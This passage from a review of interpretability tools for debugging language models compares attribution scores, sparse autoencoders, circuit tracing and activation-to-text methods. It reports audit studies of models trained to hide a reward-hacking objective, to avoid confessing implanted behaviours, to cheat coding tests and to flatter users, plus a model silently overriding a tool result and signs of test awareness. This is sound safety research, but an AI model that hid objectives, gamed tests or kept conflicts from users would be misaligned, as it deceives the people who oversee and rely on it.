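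This is better evidence of practical benefit than most of the heatmap studies, because the experiment compared the same model with and without scores and measured the quality of its answers. But AT2 had learned its weights from other HotpotQA questions, and the comparison didn't include a search tool that ranks passages by their similarity to the question. Such a tool might remove the same distractors without access to the model's attention. Pruning also keeps the passages that most influenced the first answer, so if a false passage caused the error, AT2 may keep it.

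### Turning up the attention to a word

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, calculate scores by changing the model's attention. Their method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), adds an adjustable number $\alpha_i$ to the attention that every head pays to input token $i$, before the softmax. It then searches for the values that minimise

$$-\log p(y\mid x,\alpha)+\lambda\sum_i\sigma(\alpha_i),$$

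where $y$ is the output token to explain, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards extra attention that makes $y$ more likely, and the second keeps most of the values low. The resulting $\alpha_i$ are the scores.

To test attribution methods, Zhang and colleagues hid a made-up password in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for it. With Mistral-7B and a 10,000-token prompt, ABO put 15% of the total score on the system prompt, the password sentence and the question. The best of six other methods put 5.6% there, and scoring all tokens equally would put 0.7% there. The 85% that ABO put on irrelevant text is less of a problem for debugging than it sounds, because the relevant tokens scored about 21 times the average and a developer looks at the highest-scoring tokens.

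They also removed the lowest-scoring tokens from questions about long documents. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model than most attribution studies use.

| Scores used for pruning | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all tokens | 59.0% | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient norm | 80.5% | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| AT2 | 82.1% | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
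| ABO | 82.3% | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

ABO and AT2 clearly found text that the model needed. But the results don't include accuracy on the full prompt, so they can't show whether pruning corrected any answers. The equal-scores control is also weak, because its accuracy of zero on a multiple-choice task suggests that pruning removed parts of the question or the options, which any sensible tool would keep.

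The most striking result concerns a model's errors on school mathematics problems. In one problem, 20% of the 20 students in a dance class take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 calculated 25% of all 20 students and answered that 55% take hip-hop. When the researchers increased its attention to the word "remaining", it calculated 25% of 16 and correctly answered 60%. When they did the same for 50 problems that the model had misread, it solved 45.

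However, Zhang and colleagues didn't use attribution scores to choose the words. They selected problems in which the model had overlooked a cue, then picked the cue by hand. Their result shows that extra attention to the right word can correct a misreading, which is the kind of repair needed for the failure Tan and colleagues diagnosed most often. It doesn't show that ABO, or any other method, would find the word. Zhang and colleagues also report no control, such as increasing attention to a different word, letting the model try again or writing "remaining" in capitals.

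In two other experiments with Mistral-7B, the researchers did use the scores to choose which words to change. In the first, they blanked out words in 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The average toxicity rating of the output fell from 0.53 to 0.24 with ABO and to 0.28 with AT2. In the second, they replaced the highest-scoring word in each of 5,000 neutral prompts with "positive", and the share of positive outputs rose from 46% to 82%. The best of three other attribution methods reached 68%, so the choice of word mattered. But making neutral prompts produce positive text doesn't fix a misbehaviour, and the toxicity experiment didn't compare the method with simply deleting offensive words from the prompt.

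### Tracing an answer to a retrieved passage

TracLLM has the most direct use in debugging, because it starts with a wrong answer and searches for the passages that led to it. Wang and colleagues give the example of Google's AI Overviews, which suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. The retrieved text included a joke comment from Reddit. The researchers report that TracLLM can find such comments, which would let a developer remove them or filter out similar sources. In this case, searching the retrieved text for "glue" would probably find the comment too.

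TracLLM should have a larger advantage over giving the model one passage at a time, which takes less computation, when passages work only in combination. It measures what each group of passages adds to the others and averages only the largest contributions (the top 20%, for example), so that combinations in which a passage had no effect don't lower its score.

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values finds all the responsible passages in two idealised cases. In the first, any one of the passages is enough to produce the answer, and in the second, the answer requires all of them. The first case matches the moderation model that flags either "kill" or "shoot" alone, and the second matches the one that flags only the two together. The guarantee holds only if the user asks for at least as many passages as are responsible, and a developer investigating a real failure doesn't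 know that number.

Developers can also search for the cause without scoring anything. Delta debugging, a technique from software testing, repeatedly removes parts of an input and keeps each removal if the fault remains, until only a small failing input is left. *Delta Debugging for LLM-Integrated Systems* applies this technique to language models. The paper's method also labels parts of the prompt and uses the model's written reasoning to see which parts the model relied on. The paper reports that this located the problematic text on two benchmarks. For the film crew's message, delta debugging could leave just "kill" or just "shoot". To find the other word, the developer would have to delete the first from the original message and run the search again. But each step tests whether the fault still occurs, so the developer doesn't have to interpret a score.

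## Tools that read a model's internal activity

Delta debugging and attribution scores can both identify the words that trigger a fault, but they don't show what the model computed from those words. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's false claim about a medicine. It may have learned the wrong fact in training, or it may have represented the user as someone who wants agreement. The claim could get a high score in either case, but the developer would need to correct facts in the first and discourage flattery in the second. Researchers have built tools to tell such cases apart by reading activations, the lists of numbers a network computes at each token position in each layer.

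### Features behind a bad answer

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active features, each with its own direction in activation space. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most or the output tokens it promotes. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI searched for features that cause misbehaviour, typically using an autoencoder with about 2 million features.

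The method starts with a prompt and a completion that shows the bad behaviour. Let $\mathbf a_t$ be the activation at prompt token $t$ in a middle layer, $\bar{\mathbf a}$ the average activation over many other prompts, and $\mathbf d_i$ the direction of feature $i$. The loss $L$ falls as the completion becomes more probable. If the feature helped to cause the completion, resetting it to its average level should raise the loss:

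$$(\Delta L)_{i,t}=L(\mathbf a_t\cdot\mathbf d_i\leftarrow\bar{\mathbf a}\cdot\mathbf d_i)-L(\mathbf a_t\cdot\mathbf d_i).$$

This is ablation, applied to a feature instead of a word. It takes a separate run for each feature, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate it from the gradient $\mathbf g_t$ of the loss with respect to the activation:

$$\delta_{i,t}=-(\mathbf g_t\cdot\mathbf d_i)\,\big((\mathbf a_t-\bar{\mathbf a})\cdot\mathbf d_i\big).$$

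If the slope along a feature is −0.5 and the feature is 3 units above its average, the score is 1.5. The formula is gradient times input with a baseline, applied in the middle of the network instead of at the embeddings, and it has the same weakness. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that it is a poor approximation where the output has levelled off. If either of two features could produce the completion alone, both could score near zero, like "kill" and "shoot" in the moderation model.

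They then have the model answer the same prompt without the bad behaviour, compute the scores for that answer and subtract them. Finally, they average the differences over tokens and over many pairs of answers. Because the same features recur across prompts, the average can describe a general tendency of the model. Ordinary input attribution can't do this, because averaging word scores would make little sense when different prompts contain different words.

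The first test used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model then misbehaved on unrelated subjects too. The method used 35 pairs of answers to select the 100 highest-scoring features. The output tokens closest to these features included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". The second test used 148 pairs of answers and a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't.

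Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested whether the features affected behaviour by steering the models: they subtracted a feature's direction from the faulty model's activations or added it to those of a well-behaved model. GPT-5 then graded the new answers. Many of the selected features changed the behaviour as expected. On average, the selected features worked better than the 100 features whose activity differed most between the faulty and well-behaved models. The graphs also show the typical effect of random features, a control that most studies of input attribution lack.

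The same feature had the largest effect of any feature tested in both tests. Adding it to the well-behaved models increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers called it "provocative" because it was most active on heated political argument and steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary text. A heatmap of a prompt could not have shown that two very different faults share an internal feature.

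The steering results are weaker evidence about the cause of the original faults, because pushing any model towards outrage will probably make it write outrageous things. Suppressing a feature in the faulty model is a better test, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing show those effects only in graphs and don't report whether suppression damaged the model's other answers. They also had to know what misbehaviour to look for before they could collect the pairs. No other developers tried the method, and nobody compared it with scoring the words of the prompts.

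### Tracing a calculation

Circuit tracing follows features from the input to one output. It also uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed, and draws the result as an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are learned features that a person can often label, whereas Tan and colleagues' AttnLRP graphs connect whole hidden states.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such a graph when auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

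In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the final answer, but the earlier calculation had more influence. The model had therefore processed the tool's result but overridden it, which is a different fault from overlooking it. A heatmap might have given high scores to the numbers in the problem without showing that the model had already combined them into an answer.

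A developer could learn part of this by changing the tool's result to 600 and checking whether the answer changed. The graph also doesn't show how to fix the problem. Opus 4.6 was right about the sum, so the developer would probably want the model to report the disagreement rather than trust the tool more.

The graphs leave a lot unexplained. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic trained features to replace the network's feed-forward layers, and anything the features fail to reproduce appears in the graph as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one number more than another. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tested. Anthropic estimated at the time that it took a few hours of human effort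 to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

### Turning activations into text

People need training to read features and graphs, so researchers have also taught language models to describe activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a model to accept another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. In their example, the model under study gives clues to a secret word, "tree", but never writes the word. The fine-tuned model identifies the word from the activations.

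To train an oracle, researchers need activations for which they already know the right answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists three standard sources: conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and text in which the oracle must predict the words before or after the activations it sees. The paper also identifies a problem with testing oracles. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. The simulators in Poché and colleagues' study had a similar shortcut, because they could often predict a classifier's output without using the explanation.

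Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for known answers by training two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation $\mathbf h$ in place of a word and writes a short description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average error,

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert\mathbf h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

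where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The researchers call the pair a natural language autoencoder. They measure its success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

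This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction continued to improve. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which is prompted to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbaliser starts by learning from Claude's guesses, and only the later training ties its descriptions to the activations.

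Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French barely affected reconstruction, so the verbaliser was probably not encoding hidden information in odd wording. The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them and using the change to steer the model. When Opus 4.6 had planned to end a couplet with "rabbit" and they changed the description's theme from rabbits to mice, the rhyme changed to match about half the time.

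The descriptions still contain many false statements. For the couplet, one included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These findings come from statements about the input, which, unlike statements about the model's reasoning, can be checked against the text. The rate of false statements did not fall as training continued.

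### Russian answers to English questions

One of Anthropic's cases resembles everyday debugging. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examine, the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne", and descriptions of the model's internal activity referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared. Without this evidence, a developer might have blamed that word.

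The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched for such examples and found them. The tool helped them trace the misbehaviour to a cause in the training data, which attribution scores on the prompt could not have done.

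It is less clear how much time the tool saved. A developer who sees Russian answers to English questions could search the training data for that mismatch without reading any activations. The researchers don't report how long such a search would have taken or whether anyone had tried it first.

Activation descriptions have a clearer advantage when neither the prompt nor the answer reveals the fault. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, reports signs that a model recognised it was being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. Developers who rely on such tests need to know this, because a model may behave differently in real use. The percentages are only a rough guide. The researchers counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions referred to a test, and in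 a blackmail scenario this method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing.

The method requires a lot of computation, which limits how widely developers can use it. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took 36 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. Once trained, the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token prompt would generate about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe longer transcripts in full.

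### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Anthropic has tested several of these tools on a model that it had trained to hide an objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model on invented documents about a fictional study that listed 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

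This shows that people with such access can find a hidden objective, but not which tool made it possible. Their tools included sparse autoencoders and a search of the training data. In later experiments with AI agents as auditors, sparse autoencoders helped when trained on the same data as the model, but not when trained on data without the invented documents. Autoencoders trained on the model's own data may mainly be a complicated way to search that data for incriminating text.

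Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without access to the training data, the agent found the hidden objective 12 to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and under 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the descriptions of that answer's activations, which labelled the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they revealed individual biases, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

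This is a gain over a control, but it depends on some choices that favoured the tool. The researchers read activations just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable because the old rules favoured evidence from training data, but it helps the tool they were promoting.

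Searching the right training data worked better than reading activations. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost immediately. The autoencoders didn't help these agents and were almost a distraction. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they looked mainly in data from later stages.

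### Fifty-six models with implanted behaviours

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works on other faults, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to mistaken users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, two ways of implanting it (example conversations or documents describing it) and two methods of training the model not to confess.

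The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and most configurations added one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses. Another language model counted the run as a success if any guess matched the implanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 configurations. The table gives success rates over all 56 models for the configurations with reported totals.

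| What the agent could use besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers that the model has to continue from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of the same three techniques, without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated behaviour-testing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
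| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked without reading the model's internal activity. In each, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. The same techniques did not help the agent when it had to write the prompts itself.

Tools that read or changed activations helped, on average, only on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Activation oracles and a form of steering that encourages confession did best. On models that had learned from example conversations, again with the weaker training, the average was about 34% with or without the tools. With the stronger training, the tools averaged more than 3 points below chat alone on both kinds of model.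 Sparse autoencoders helped little in any group.

The batch tools had two advantages in this comparison. They could write new prompts to suit a hint from the agent, while activation oracles and sparse autoencoders analysed the same 50 generic prompts every time. And the second model's work didn't count towards the 25,000 tokens. A tool that read activations on equally varied prompts might have done better.

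In one case, tools for reading activations helped an agent by suggesting a subject to ask about. The model under investigation was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised that to 8 by showing features about regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the batch tools raised it to 15.

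### When good evidence doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator agent. They gave a tool's outputs to a language model and asked it either to guess the behaviour or, if it already knew the behaviour, to judge whether each output was strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

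Agents that could have the model continue raw text never did so in two-thirds of runs, although the tool was useful. Other tools distracted them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many pursued wrong ideas from the summaries. Models steered towards honesty reported faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those too.

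Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

The same gap could affect input attribution. Many of the studies described earlier measure whether a method ranks the right word first, on the assumption that a developer would notice it and know what to do. AuditBench suggests that this assumption can be wrong even when the evidence is accurate. Its investigator was a fairly weak agent, though, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. The benchmark didn't include human investigators.

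None of AuditBench's 13 configurations scored input tokens, so its results don't show whether input attribution would help an auditor. One behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic, suggests where it would fall short. Attribution might highlight the word "Anthropic" once the agent had such a response, but to get one the agent first had to think of mentioning the company. The agent usually succeeded when it had the model write users' messages, because the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. None of the tools that use activations helped.

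### Simpler baselines and changing priorities

Sparse autoencoders have done worse than simpler methods in other tests. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma 2 models and detecting concepts in their activations. Prompting was best at steering, and a method that subtracts one average activation from another was among the best at detection. Sparse autoenconers were not competitive at either. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported the same year that sparse autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes trained directly on activations.

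In these tests, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or produce, so they could train a simple method for it. Features may still help someone who doesn't know what to look for, as in the AI regulation case. But a sensible label isn't enough to show that a feature is informative, because the dead-salmon warning about random networks also applies to sparse autoencoders.

Developers may not need to train a dictionary of features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons from open models according to what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours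 in fine-tuned models.

Two large research teams have since changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards solving practical problems and measuring the results. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in writing and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

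Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so their faults are harder to find by reading what they write. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring tools that read activations directly. Anthropic has also had to investigate real incidents, including attacks by its models on outside computer systems. Such investigations often depend on knowing which contextual factors drove a model's decision, which input attribution tries to identify.

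### Comparison with input attribution

The table compares what each kind of tool requires and what researchers have shown it can do.

| Tool | Access and cost | Fault it can help to explain | Benefit measured against a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Output probabilities or weights; from one forward and backward pass to thousands of runs | Part of the prompt that influenced an output | Some gains for people editing a classifier's input; none measured for developers fixing prompts |
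| Sparse autoencoder features | Weights and a trained autoencoder; little extra computation per prompt | Internal tendency that recurs across prompts | Mixed results for AI auditors; none measured for developers |
| Circuit tracing | Weights and trained features; hours of reading per graph | Intermediate step in producing one output | None measured |
| Activations turned into text | Weights and extra trained models; about 500 tokens per activation for natural language autoencoders | Information that the model uses but doesn't write down | Gains for AI auditors in some tests; none measured for developers |

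A developer who uses a closed model through a hosted service can't use any of the last three. Developers who run open models have more choice, since Anthropic has released trained natural language autoencoders for several of them, along with training code. But a developer who can only edit the prompt may not be able to act on what these tools reveal. A developer who learns that a "provocative" feature caused a rude answer still doesn't know which sentence to change. The latent attribution formula gives each token a score before averaging, so it could show where in the prompt the feature had its effect, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing used only the averages.

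None of the studies described here compares how many faults one group of developers fixes using input attribution with how many another group fixes using a tool that reads internal activity. Two come somewhat close. Eidt and Feldhus showed the same students a heatmap and two displays of internal activity, but tested comprehension with separate questions for each display. Tan and colleagues applied heatmaps and attribution graphs to the same wrong answers, and the graphs seem to have explained very few that the heatmaps hadn't. But their graphs had no learned features, so they couldn't have revealed an intermediate result like the 491 that Opus 4.6 had calculated before it called the tool.
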